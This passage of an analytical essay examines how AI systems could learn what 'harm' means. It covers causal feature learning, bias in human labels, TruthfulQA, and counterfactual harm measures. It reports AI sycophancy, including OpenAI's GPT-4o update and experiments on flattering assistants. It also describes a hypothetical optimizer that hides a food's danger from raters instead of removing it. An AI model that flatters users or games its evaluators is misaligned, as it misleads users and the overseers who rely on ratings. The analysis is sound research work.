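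The same problem can arise for "harmful". Suppose doctors in two towns use the word when deciding which drugs to withhold. Northtown doctors apply it to drugs that shorten patients' lives, and Southtown doctors apply it to drugs that leave patients less able to pursue their aims. A heart drug would give a painter two more years but leave her too drowsy to paint. The Northtown doctors call it harmless and the Southtown doctors call it harmful. They agree about all its effects on her heart and alertness but disagree about whether she should take it.

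Väyrynen replies that the thought experiment does not threaten Boyd's theory. According to that theory, people use "good" to refer to goodness only if they tend to get closer to the truth about goodness. If the views of the two planets' inhabitants converge, they were probably talking about the same property and had different theories of it. If their views remain different and neither bias nor luck explains why, the inhabitants of at least one planet are failing to learn about goodness. The two peoples must then differ in the role that "good" plays in their lives, in the truth of their early beliefs, or in the reliability of their reasoning. Väyrynen argues that, given such a difference, it is no longer obvious that both peoples mean the same thing by "good".

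The reply depends on the assumption that there is a single property of goodness to learn about, and Väyrynen leaves open whether Boyd's condition on reference is correct. He also notes that some philosophers think people can disagree even when they use a word for different properties. For instance, the doctors in the two towns could disagree about what to do for the painter even if they meant different things by "harmful".

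Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) reports that extending the causal theory of reference to moral terms has proven difficult. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to show that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defend their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

The outcome matters little for birthwort bread, because kidney failure shortens people's lives and ruins their plans, so doctors in both towns would call the bread harmful. It matters for the heart drug, because the doctors agree about the drug's effects but disagree about whether it is harmful.

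### What a food does and whether that is bad for someone

A judgment of harm therefore has a causal part, about what something does (such as scarring the kidneys), and an evaluative part, about whether that effect leaves a particular person worse off. A hot chili may burn two diners' mouths equally but leave only one of them worse off, because the other ordered the dish for the burn.

Railton describes a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, which people often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon help. Another traveler, Tad, has the same condition but wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Lonnie could be just as confident in his choice as Tad and still feel no better after the milk.

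Lonnie's mistake is about causes. He wants his stomach to settle, and he is right that this would be good for him, but milk won't settle it. Ethiopian women who give up milk to have an easier birth make the same kind of mistake.

Railton also uses Lonnie to explain what makes something good for a person. He imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, mind and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and he picks clear liquids. The liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus prefers them. Lonnie-Plus prefers them because he knows those facts.

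Railton compares an ideal judge of a person's interests to someone who knows all the physics relevant to radioactive decay. She might give a uranium sample a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. She would choose that number because the physical chance is one in five, and her choice would not affect the uranium. In the same way, an ideal judge can be an excellent guide to a person's interests without creating them. The judge takes the person's own tastes into account, so two people can have different interests without either being mistaken.

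Other philosophers doubt that the idea of a fully informed self makes sense for larger choices. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could learn what every possible life is like from the inside and then compare them all, because living some lives requires ignorance of others. For example, a farmer's contentment might depend on never having known city life. Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that absorbing so much information could turn someone into a different sort of person. It would then be unclear why the new person's preferences should decide what is good for the original one.

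Railton anticipated some of these difficulties. He admits that full information may change the desires one is trying to discover, and that the order in which people learn things might matter. He suggests starting with small changes in belief. We can say fairly definitely what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him, even if nobody can say what he would want if he knew everything. The objections are therefore weak against claims about milk or birthwort, where one missing fact explains the mistake, but much stronger against a system's predictions about which career or religion a fully informed person would choose.

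### Where a person's own word may be final

Suppose a villager living near the Danube learns that her kidneys are failing. Her doctor offers dialysis, in which a machine filters her blood, but the nearest clinic is so far away that she would have to leave her farm. She can be wrong about some of the questions she faces and has much more authority over others.

| Question | Can she be wrong? |
|---|---|
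| Does the bread damage her kidneys? | Yes, and so can everyone she knows |
| Is she in pain now? | Hardly ever, if she is sincere |
| Would she be unhappy living near the clinic? | Yes, because this is a forecast |
| Are the extra years worth leaving the farm? | Perhaps not, once she understands what both choices involve |
| Does her health count among her interests if she says she does not care about it? | Philosophers disagree |

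Her unhappiness near the clinic would be her own feeling, but a prediction about it is a causal judgment, like Lonnie's prediction about milk. She might expect to hate the town and then make friends there. Her report after a year in town would be much better evidence than her forecast, if she still remembered life on the farm.

The patient's choice between extra years on dialysis and the farm is the strongest candidate for a question that her own judgment settles. A doctor can tell her how long patients usually live with and without dialysis, but he can't measure how much the farm should matter to her. Her answer deserves less weight if her family has pressured her or if she has misunderstood the treatment. Otherwise, it is hard to say what fact she could be missing.

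Feinberg holds that health is in a person's interest even if she does not want it. If he is right, she could be wrong to say that losing her kidneys does her no harm at all, but she could still be right that keeping her farm matters more to her than keeping her health. Someone who thinks that interests depend entirely on a person's informed wants would treat her judgment on both as final.

A villager who has never heard of birthwort is wrong to call her bread safe, but that does not mean a system may overrule her. Demski, in his reply to Wentworth, points out that a person could reasonably object to an AI's plans if it acted on beliefs she did not trust, even if it understood her values perfectly. The villager likewise has good reason to want an explanation before a machine throws her bread away.

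A developer who collects labels can keep the two parts of harm separate by asking people separately what they think a food does and how bad that would be for them. If a villager says that goat meat causes fevers and that a fever at harvest time would ruin her year, a study of people who eat goat could show that she is wrong about the cause, but it would give the developer no reason to change her judgment of how bad a fever would be.

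## How the chosen effect decides what is grouped as harmful

Asking villagers separately what a food does and how bad that would be doesn't settle which effect a learner should use to group the food with others. Birthwort bread fills people up, costs them money and scars their kidneys. Before anyone suspected the bread, it also led people to call it wholesome. Each effect would group the bread with different foods.

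Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, introduced a method that makes the choice of effect explicit. Causal feature learning starts from detailed states, such as all the pixels of an image or everything in a dish, and one effect of interest, the target T. It puts two states x₁ and x₂ in the same group when

P(T | do(x₁)) = P(T | do(x₂)).

P(T | do(x)) gives the probability of each value of T when someone sets the state to x, for example by serving a dish instead of waiting to see who chooses it. Each group is one value of a macro-variable, a coarse variable that ignores details that make no difference to T. Chalupka (2017) gives the example of temperature in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*. Two bodies of gas have the same temperature if their particles have the same average energy, however the individual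 particles move.

### Four foods and two targets

Suppose a researcher in a village shows people four foods and asks whether each is harmful. For each food, she also knows how likely a villager who eats it regularly is to fall ill within 30 years. The village and all the numbers are made up.

| Food | Probability that a villager calls it harmful | Probability that the eater falls ill |
|---|---|---|
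| Badly prepared cassava | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Bread with birthwort seeds | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Goat meat | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Clean bread | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If T is "a person calls it harmful", the method groups cassava with goat and the contaminated bread with the clean bread. If T is "the eater falls ill", it groups cassava with the contaminated bread and goat with the clean bread. Each grouping is correct for its target. More labels would not turn the first grouping into the second, because villagers who cannot tell the breads apart will call them harmful equally often.

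Groups made for one target cause problems when someone uses them to control another. A kitchen that serves only bread, which villagers accept, can't predict how many children will fall ill without knowing what share of the loaves are clean. The risk of illness is 4.8 percent if nine loaves in ten are clean and 16 percent if half are. Chalupka describes the same problem with total cholesterol, which adds together a kind that promotes heart disease and a kind that protects against it. Lowering total cholesterol affects the heart differently depending on which kind falls, so advice to lower it is ambiguous.

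A developer could instead use both targets at once, which would put each of the four foods in its own group. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) demonstrates this with 100 simulated neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar makes some neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them fire rhythmically with the same probability. The method groups images only by whether they contain a horizontal bar if the target is the pulse, and only by whether they contain a vertical bar if the target is the rhythm. With both responses as the target, it produces four groups: images with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both or neither.

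Chalupka and colleagues see coarser groupings as a way to ignore causal information that is not of interest. The difference between the two breads matters a great deal to a school kitchen, but a developer who chooses people's judgments as the target discards that difference.

Chalupka thinks macro-variables should depend on the task, and rejects the idea that there is one true set of categories for describing the world. The categories still aren't arbitrary. Once the developer has chosen illness as the target, the foods' effects on people determine the groups, and the villagers can be wrong about which foods belong together.

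Chalupka and colleagues also ran an experiment with human judgment as the target. They trained neural networks to change images of handwritten digits as little as possible so that people would read them as different digits, for example a 9 as a 0. In each round, 200 online workers labeled 10,000 altered images, with five workers judging each image. The researchers added the majority answer for each image to the training data, and the networks became better at changing what people saw.

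Human judgment works well as a target for digits, since a shape that nearly everyone reads as a 7 is a 7 for most purposes, but it works badly for harm. If the target were "a villager calls it harmful", the same procedure would look for the smallest change to a dish that stops villagers from calling it harmful. For badly prepared cassava, that might mean adding a strong spice that hides the bitterness but leaves the cyanide in the food.

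### What records can show without experiments

Testing thousands of foods one at a time would be slow, and feeding people suspected poisons would be wrong. A developer would therefore like to learn the groups from records of what people already eat. Such records give P(T | x), here the rate of illness among people who happened to eat x. That rate can differ from P(T | do(x)) because of confounders, factors that influence both what people eat and whether they fall ill.

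Chalupka and colleagues give the example of a barometer. Its needle predicts the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not cause rain. Moving it might, however, cause someone to pack an umbrella. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, describe a similar problem in genetics. Laboratory mice are heavier than mice from wild-derived strains, so a mutation common in the wild-derived strains is correlated with low body weight even if it has no effect on weight.

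The Causal Coarsening Theorem, which Chalupka and colleagues proved, describes how far records can still help. Except on a set of measure zero, foods with exactly the same observed rate of illness also have the same actual effect on illness, so each group formed by observed rate fits entirely inside a group formed by effect.

Foods with different observed rates of illness may still have the same effect. If poorer families eat more goat and poverty itself makes people ill, goat eaters will fall ill more often than people who eat clean bread. Grouping foods by recorded illness rates would separate the two, and only an experiment would show that they have the same effect.

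The theorem can greatly reduce the number of experiments a developer needs. If 10,000 foods fall into 20 groups by observed rates, the developer can test one food from each group and then merge the groups whose test foods had the same effect. That takes 20 experiments instead of 10,000. For toxins, these might be animal experiments like the one in which Ivić fed birthwort seeds to rabbits. Some experiments are still necessary because, according to Chalupka and colleagues, records alone cannot, in general, determine which states have the same effect.

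The theorem holds "except on a set of measure zero." The proof treats each possible combination of probabilities as a point in a space, and a set of measure zero takes up no volume in that space, just as an ideal line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A point picked at random on the sheet has zero probability of being on the line, even though the line exists. Similarly, the theorem has exceptions, and Chalupka and colleagues construct some.

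As an exception for the two breads, suppose half the villagers are robust and half are frail, and contaminated bread adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk of illness.

| | Risk for robust villagers | Risk for frail villagers | Risk if everyone ate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bread | 2% | 22% | 12% |
| Contaminated bread | 12% | 32% | 22% |

Suppose that 75 percent of the people who choose clean bread are frail, compared with 25 percent of those who choose contaminated bread. Exactly 17 percent of the people who eat each bread fall ill, so grouping the breads by recorded illness would put them together. If the shares were 74 and 26 percent instead, the illness rates would be 16.8 and 17.2 percent, and grouping by perfect records would separate the breads.

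In real, imperfect records, a near balance can mislead a developer almost as easily as an exact one, because a study would need well over 100,000 eaters of each bread to distinguish 16.8 from 17.2 percent reliably. The theorem does not rule out near balances because, unlike exact ones, they take up volume.

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) add that the result matters only if volume is the right guide to which combinations of probabilities to expect. Volume may not be the right guide for food. If families stop giving frail relatives whichever bread seems to make them ill, the observed rates of illness for the different breads will move closer together.

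Groups based only on records can also suggest effects that are not real. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, applied the method to data from an American job training program. It grouped many young people who had received training with others who had not, which suggests that training did little for the young. Huang and colleagues warn that without random assignment, the same pattern could appear because young people with better prospects had skipped the training.

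### Grouping by what matters to someone

The grouping rule is also strict, because it separates any two states whose effects differ at all. Two foods that cause illness with probabilities of 0.300 and 0.301 would go into different groups. Huang and colleagues point out that if every state has a different effect, every state gets its own group.

Kinney and Watson propose a pragmatic version of the method that ignores differences irrelevant to the decision-maker. It uses utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each result. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each result is if the person takes that option.

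In their example, someone is deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. Each cell below gives the probability of dying at a certain age, with the utility of that result in parentheses.

| Habit | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) |
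| Nothing | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) |

The probabilities are for illustration only. They make Marlboro smokers 26 times as likely as nonsmokers to reach 90.

The original method separates the two brands because a 2.6 percent chance of dying before 50 is not exactly equal to a 2.4 percent chance. It also groups two results together when they are equally likely under every option. Death before 50 and death at 90 or later have the same probability in each row, so the method merges them. A concept of harm built on that grouping could not distinguish an early death from a very long life.

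The pragmatic version begins with the expected utilities:

- Marlboro: (0.026 × −950) + (0.25 × 1,100) + (0.698 × 2,100) + (0.026 × 2,150) = 1,772.00
- Other brand: (0.024 × −990) + (0.25 × 1,050) + (0.702 × 2,050) + (0.024 × 2,145) = 1,729.32
- Nothing: (0.001 × −1,000) + (0.05 × 1,000) + (0.948 × 2,000) + (0.001 × 2,050) = 1,947.05

Kinney and Watson put the options with the highest expected utility in one group and all the others in a second. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, so the two brands end up together in the second group. They merge two results only if the person values them equally under every option. Dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later have very different utilities, so these results stay separate.

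A developer can also relax the strict rule without using anyone's preferences. Simoes and colleagues compress the detailed states while keeping a chosen amount of control over the target, which could merge the two brands because they differ so little. But they measure control by how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the target. This measure would be the same if "dies before 50" and "lives past 90" swapped places, so a developer can't use it to tell which effects are bad.

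The pragmatic version takes account of what is bad, but it does not grade harm, because its cause variable has only two values, best and not best. If the smoker had another option that would certainly kill her before 50, the method would group it with the cigarettes. If she had an option slightly better than not smoking, such as not smoking and taking a daily walk, the method would group not smoking with the cigarettes, even though not smoking would be no more dangerous than before.

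A developer who wanted degrees of harm could keep the expected utilities and rank the options by them. An earlier step of Kinney and Watson's procedure comes close to this by grouping options that have equal expected utility in the records. In one simulation, four options had expected utilities of 2.25, 2.25, 4.50 and 7.50, and this step sorted them into three groups. If experiments confirmed those values, the final step would merge the three lower options into one group. Even a full ranking would not by itself measure actual harm, because measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

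The pragmatic version also needs utilities, which Kinney and Watson obtain from a person's preferences. Human judgment is therefore still an input, even when the records of illness are perfect, and it can have a large effect on the result. The original method had found four wind patterns in Pacific weather records, including those associated with El Niño and La Niña. When Kinney and Watson reanalyzed the records for an imaginary agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C, their method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that cause El Niño.

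Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such a method only repeats what someone cares about and discovers nothing about the world. They reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. This reply is reasonable for the weather, since the agent's preferences did not determine which winds warm the sea. It is less reassuring for harm, because people's preferences can reflect mistaken beliefs about causes.

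In the smoking example, the utilities depend on the habit as well as the age at death, so a false belief can affect them. Suppose a villager instead assigns a utility of 100 to staying healthy and 0 to falling ill, whatever she eats. Given the illness probabilities for the four foods, goat and clean bread each have an expected utility of 98, while cassava and the contaminated bread each have 70, so the method correctly groups goat with clean bread.

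But suppose she believes that eating goat angers her ancestors, and so assigns a utility of only 40 to eating goat and staying healthy. The expected utility of goat falls to 39.2. The method now groups goat with the two toxic foods, and a ranking would put it below the bread that destroys kidneys.

The developer could prevent this by asking her to value only the results, without telling her which food led to them. That would also remove some good reasons for preferring one food to another, such as taste. The developer could count taste as a result, but then someone would have to find out how much each villager enjoyed her meal, probably by asking her.

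## Training on human judgments

A developer who groups foods by their effects still has to ask people how much those effects matter to them. Training on human judgments also relies on people to say what the effects are, so the labels include their mistakes about causes.

A simple model separates the mistakes that judges share from those they make individually. For each food and each judge,

label = h + b + e.

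Here h is the food's actual harm, and b is the shared bias, which is how far the judges as a group rate that food too high or too low. Individual noise, e, is whatever varies from judge to judge, such as a misread question or a recent stomach ache.

Suppose villagers rate foods from 0 (harmless) to 100 (deadly). Bread with birthwort seeds deserves a 60, but they give it 10 on average, so its shared bias is −50. Badly prepared cassava has no shared bias. For both foods the noise has a variance σ² of 100, so a single rating typically lands about 10 points from the villagers' average. If the judges' noise is independent, averaging n judges divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias as it was. The expected squared error of the average is

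b² + σ²/n.

The square root of this is the typical error in points:

| Food | One judge | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Badly prepared cassava | 10 | 1 |
| Bread with birthwort seeds | 51 | 50 |

Hiring 99 more judges gives the developer an excellent label for the cassava and almost no improvement for the bread.

Whether a mistake counts as bias or noise depends partly on whom the developer asks. If one family in ten rates goat meat 80 points too high, labels from that family alone have a bias of 80, while labels drawn equally from all ten families have a bias of 8. Asking more families would not have helped with the birthwort bread, because none suspected it.

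A model that fits the labels as well as possible learns the bias. If training minimizes squared error, the best prediction for a food is the average label it would receive, which is h + b. The model can predict the bias, unlike the noise, because the bias is there every time. On the villagers' labels, predicting 10 for the contaminated bread gives an average squared error of 100, while predicting the correct 60 gives 2,600, so training pushes the model away from the truth. Comparisons, which developers use in RLHF, cancel a bias that raises every rating equally, but villagers comparing the contaminated bread with goat would still pick the bread.

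### Popular misconceptions in training text

Language models first learn by imitating human-written text. A popular misconception in that text works much like a shared bias in labels. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat such misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, including some about food and health myths. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which is a false alarm. It also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, a belief that could delay treatment.

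The best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. In one family of models, the smallest was truthful on 43.6 percent and the largest on 26.8 percent. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. This fits the idea that a model with more capacity learns people's errors more accurately.

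Part of the decline occurred because "No comment" counted as a truthful answer and small models gave uninformative answers more often. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question.

Human ratings helped with this problem. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's preferences, was more truthful than the original. Raters who judge one answer at a time can reject a myth that is common on the web, so the bias they share may be smaller than the bias in web text.

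Newer models have higher reported scores. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed 81.88 for Qwen3-235B and 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in May 2026. These numbers may not be comparable with the 58 percent, because the benchmark has more than one scoring method. The questions have also been public since 2021, so the answers may be in newer models' training data. Even without these problems, a high score would show only that a model avoids misconceptions that someone has already corrected. An answer key written in 1950 would probably have had the wrong answer to a question about the Danube bread.

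### Choosing what looks safest

The school kitchen that picked the cheapest dishes concentrated its errors only because the toxic foods happened to be cheap. Picking the dishes with the lowest predicted harm concentrates errors even without that coincidence, because it favors dishes whose danger people badly underrate as well as dishes that are safe.

Suppose that actual harm and shared bias vary independently across dishes, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest predicted harm among 10 dishes will be about 22 points below average, and the lowest among 1,000 will be about 46 points below. Only half of each reduction reflects lower actual harm, because harm and bias contribute equally to the differences in prediction. The wider search finds a safer dish, but it also roughly doubles the gap between the dish's predicted and actual harm.

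A system that searches for dishes with low predicted harm may change people's opinion of a dish instead of changing the dish, if that is easier. For example, soaking cassava for three days removes the cyanide, while adding a strong spice only hides the bitterness. If soaking doesn't lower the predicted harm more than the spice does, a system that also tries to save time will choose the spice.

The trained model also makes its own errors, especially on dishes unlike any in its training data. A developer can catch some of these by asking villagers to rate the dishes the model chose. New ratings would not catch the spiced cassava, because the villagers would be fooled too.

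In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version produced responses aimed at pleasing users, which validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

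OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, and averaging millions of ratings does not remove a preference that most users share.

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

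This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. A 2024 paper by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also points to ratings as a cause. It found sycophancy to be general among AI assistants and "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

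### Experiments on flattering assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people and how they rate it. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

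The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

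| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who read approving replies also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. They often described the flattering assistant as objective or fair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones.

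A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize. It is less certain that those replies harmed anyone. Participants reported their intentions right after reading, before they could see what happened to the relationship, and they might have rated the replies differently later. In the live chat, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, according to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and the flattering assistant would have been correct about them.

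The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The lower ratings could therefore partly reflect a dislike of being scolded. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so they showed that the incentive to flatter exists but not how strongly it would affect a trained model.

### Disagreement among judges

The simple model treats differences between judges as noise. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found that some of these differences are systematic. They asked 100 people in the United States to each rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI would be. The scale ran from 0 (for example, a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (for example, a request for help trafficking children).

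People disagreed most about moderately to fairly harmful requests. One example was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm, which a nurse and someone in danger might both ask. Raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits, whereas the content of the requests explained 27 percent.

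Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the ratings. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points when it was given 100 of a person's other ratings, and by 25.6 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A developer who averages the labels discards the individual ratings that made the more accurate predictions possible.

An average can also hide a difference in actual harm. Suppose half of a group is allergic to peanuts, and each member rates from 0 to 100 how harmful a peanut sandwich would be to them. The allergic half answers 100 and the rest answer 0. The average is 50, which is wrong for everyone even though each person answered correctly.

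Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so their raters probably disagreed more than people do about ordinary ones. They also had no record of what happened after such requests, so they could not say which raters were right. Agreement among the raters would not have shown that they were right either. The Danube villagers wrongly agreed that their bread was safe, so a developer who sent only disputed foods to a laboratory would not have had the bread tested.

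### What judgments are good for

People can give judgments quickly and cheaply. Li and colleagues paid their raters $15 an hour, so all 15,000 ratings would have cost about $1,900 if each took half a minute. The researchers who tested peanut feeding had to follow 640 children until they were five to answer one question. Quick feedback also lets a developer correct mistakes. OpenAI recognized the problem with GPT-4o, which human feedback had probably helped to cause, within about two days of finishing the release, partly from what users told it.

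Cheap ratings are most useful when judges can recognize the harm in the time they have. A taster can tell at once that milk has gone sour, but she could eat the birthwort-contaminated Danube bread every day for years without noticing the harm. In a case like that, a developer may buy more labels of the same kind because they are cheap, but this reduces only random error. A few hours of a kidney specialist's time would cost more per label and might be more useful, though before the 1990s most specialists would have missed the birthwort too.

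Judgments can also cover harms that have not happened and that nobody should allow to happen. Raters can label a request for instructions on trafficking children as harmful without waiting to see what someone does with them, because they know what trafficking does to its victims. Similarly, an engineer can reject a dam design from the drawings because a flaw could make the dam collapse, while a record of outcomes would not show the flaw until the dam had failed.

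Such forecasts are much weaker when the danger is unlike anything the judges know. In 1900, most people shown a fireproof asbestos blanket would probably have called it a safety device. Judges may also give too little weight to some kinds of harm. Li and colleagues found that, after accounting for requests' other features, raters gave higher scores to requests involving immediate physical danger or crime and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. That could be a sensible ranking or a shared bias. When a system refuses a request because of such a forecast, nobody finds out what would have happened, so the developer gets no evidence from the refusal for correcting the judges.

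Human judgments also express rights and norms that records of illness or cost don't contain. If a nurse secretly reads a patient's diary and never tells anyone, the patient may still recover on schedule and the hospital's records stay the same, but most people would say that the nurse wronged the patient. A care robot could learn from such judgments to leave the diary closed, but not from recovery times alone. Li and colleagues found that requests touching on fundamental rights or fairness tended to receive higher harm ratings.

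When one label covers both violated rights and damage, a system trained on it can learn the wrong thing about either. For example, if villagers call goat harmful because eating it breaks a family rule, the system may warn visitors that the meat will make them ill. Norms also differ between groups, and a majority can outvote the people whose rights are at stake. Cheng and colleagues caution that the verdicts on the Reddit forum may reflect the norms of one population.

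People may also endorse a norm in general but reward violations of it in practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's guide to model behavior had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Both the guide and the thumbs-up that users gave to flattering answers reflect human judgments. A developer has to decide which of these judgments to train on, and can't determine this from the ratings.

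Finally, judgments can carry knowledge that the people making them can't justify. The Fijian women who avoid toxic fish in pregnancy mostly can't explain the danger correctly, but a model trained on their labels would still learn that pregnant women should avoid moray eel. Similarly, OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, though they had no measurements to support this and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI later concluded that they had noticed something its tests had missed, and it now plans to let such concerns block a release even when the test results look good.

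This kind of knowledge is hard to tell from an unfounded belief. An Ethiopian villager who avoids milk in pregnancy may have learned the rule from her mother and feel as sure of it as a Fijian woman does of the rule against eel. Inherited judgments deserve more trust when the people who hold them have faced the danger for generations and would have suffered for being wrong. They deserve less when conditions have changed, as when a village starts eating a fish from distant waters.

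Expert testers of AI models have had only a few years to learn from their mistakes. OpenAI describes one case in which testers' unease was justified, but does not say how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that number, a developer can't tell how much weight to give the next such warning.

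## Training on realized consequences

To learn how often testers' unease is justified, a developer would have to find out what happened after the updates that worried them. Outcome supervision trains a system on records of what happened. If a child falls ill after supper, the record of her illness is the same whether her parents thought the food was wholesome or forbidden, so a system trained on such records need not learn the parents' mistakes.

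An illness that follows a meal may have nothing to do with the food. Suppose villagers fall ill after 30 percent of meals of a toxic food and 5 percent of meals of a safe one. Of 100 people who eat the toxic food, 30 fall ill. If the toxic food never prevents an illness, 5 of those 30 would have fallen ill after a safe meal too, and the toxic food harmed the other 25. A record of who fell ill doesn't show which 25 the food harmed.

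### Measuring harm against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for this comparison. It requires a default action, the alternative against which someone measures the harm, such as serving a safe meal or giving no drug. When action a leads to outcome y, the harm compared with default action d is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max(0, U(d, y′) − U(a, y)).

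The sum is over every outcome y′ that the default might have led to, and P(y′ | a, y) is the probability of y′ under the default, given what happened. U is the person's utility. The max sets the harm to zero wherever the person did at least as well as she would have under the default, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

If health has a utility of 1 and illness a utility of 0, the harm to a villager who fell ill after eating the toxic food is the probability that a safe meal would have left her healthy, which is 25/30, or about 0.83. The harm to a villager who stayed healthy is zero. The expected harm is the average over all 100 eaters, 0.25, which a kitchen can use when deciding whether to serve the food.

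The main example in *Counterfactual harm* is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent, who are allergic to it. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
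|---|---|---|
| Would have lived anyway, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but the treatment saves them | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died anyway, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived, but the treatment kills them | 0 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive under either treatment, but compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10. Treatment 2 kills ten patients but saves ten more from the disease than treatment 1 does. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

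A randomized trial would find 80 percent survival with each treatment and 50 percent without. It could not fill in the table, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore generally calculate only limits on the share of people harmed. Here, each treatment could have killed at most 20 in 100 patients, since only 20 died, and may have killed none. Doctors would need further evidence to tell the treatments apart, such as autopsies showing whether patients died from the disease or from an allergic reaction.

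A causal model can supply the missing comparisons if its assumptions are right. Richens and colleagues chose doses of aripiprazole, a drug for psychosis, using a model that other researchers had fitted to results from randomized trials. They defined utility as the improvement in a patient's symptoms and took no drug as the default. To make the choice of dose harm-averse, they replaced the utility U with U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it receives. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day when λ was 0 and 17.3 milligrams when λ was 100.

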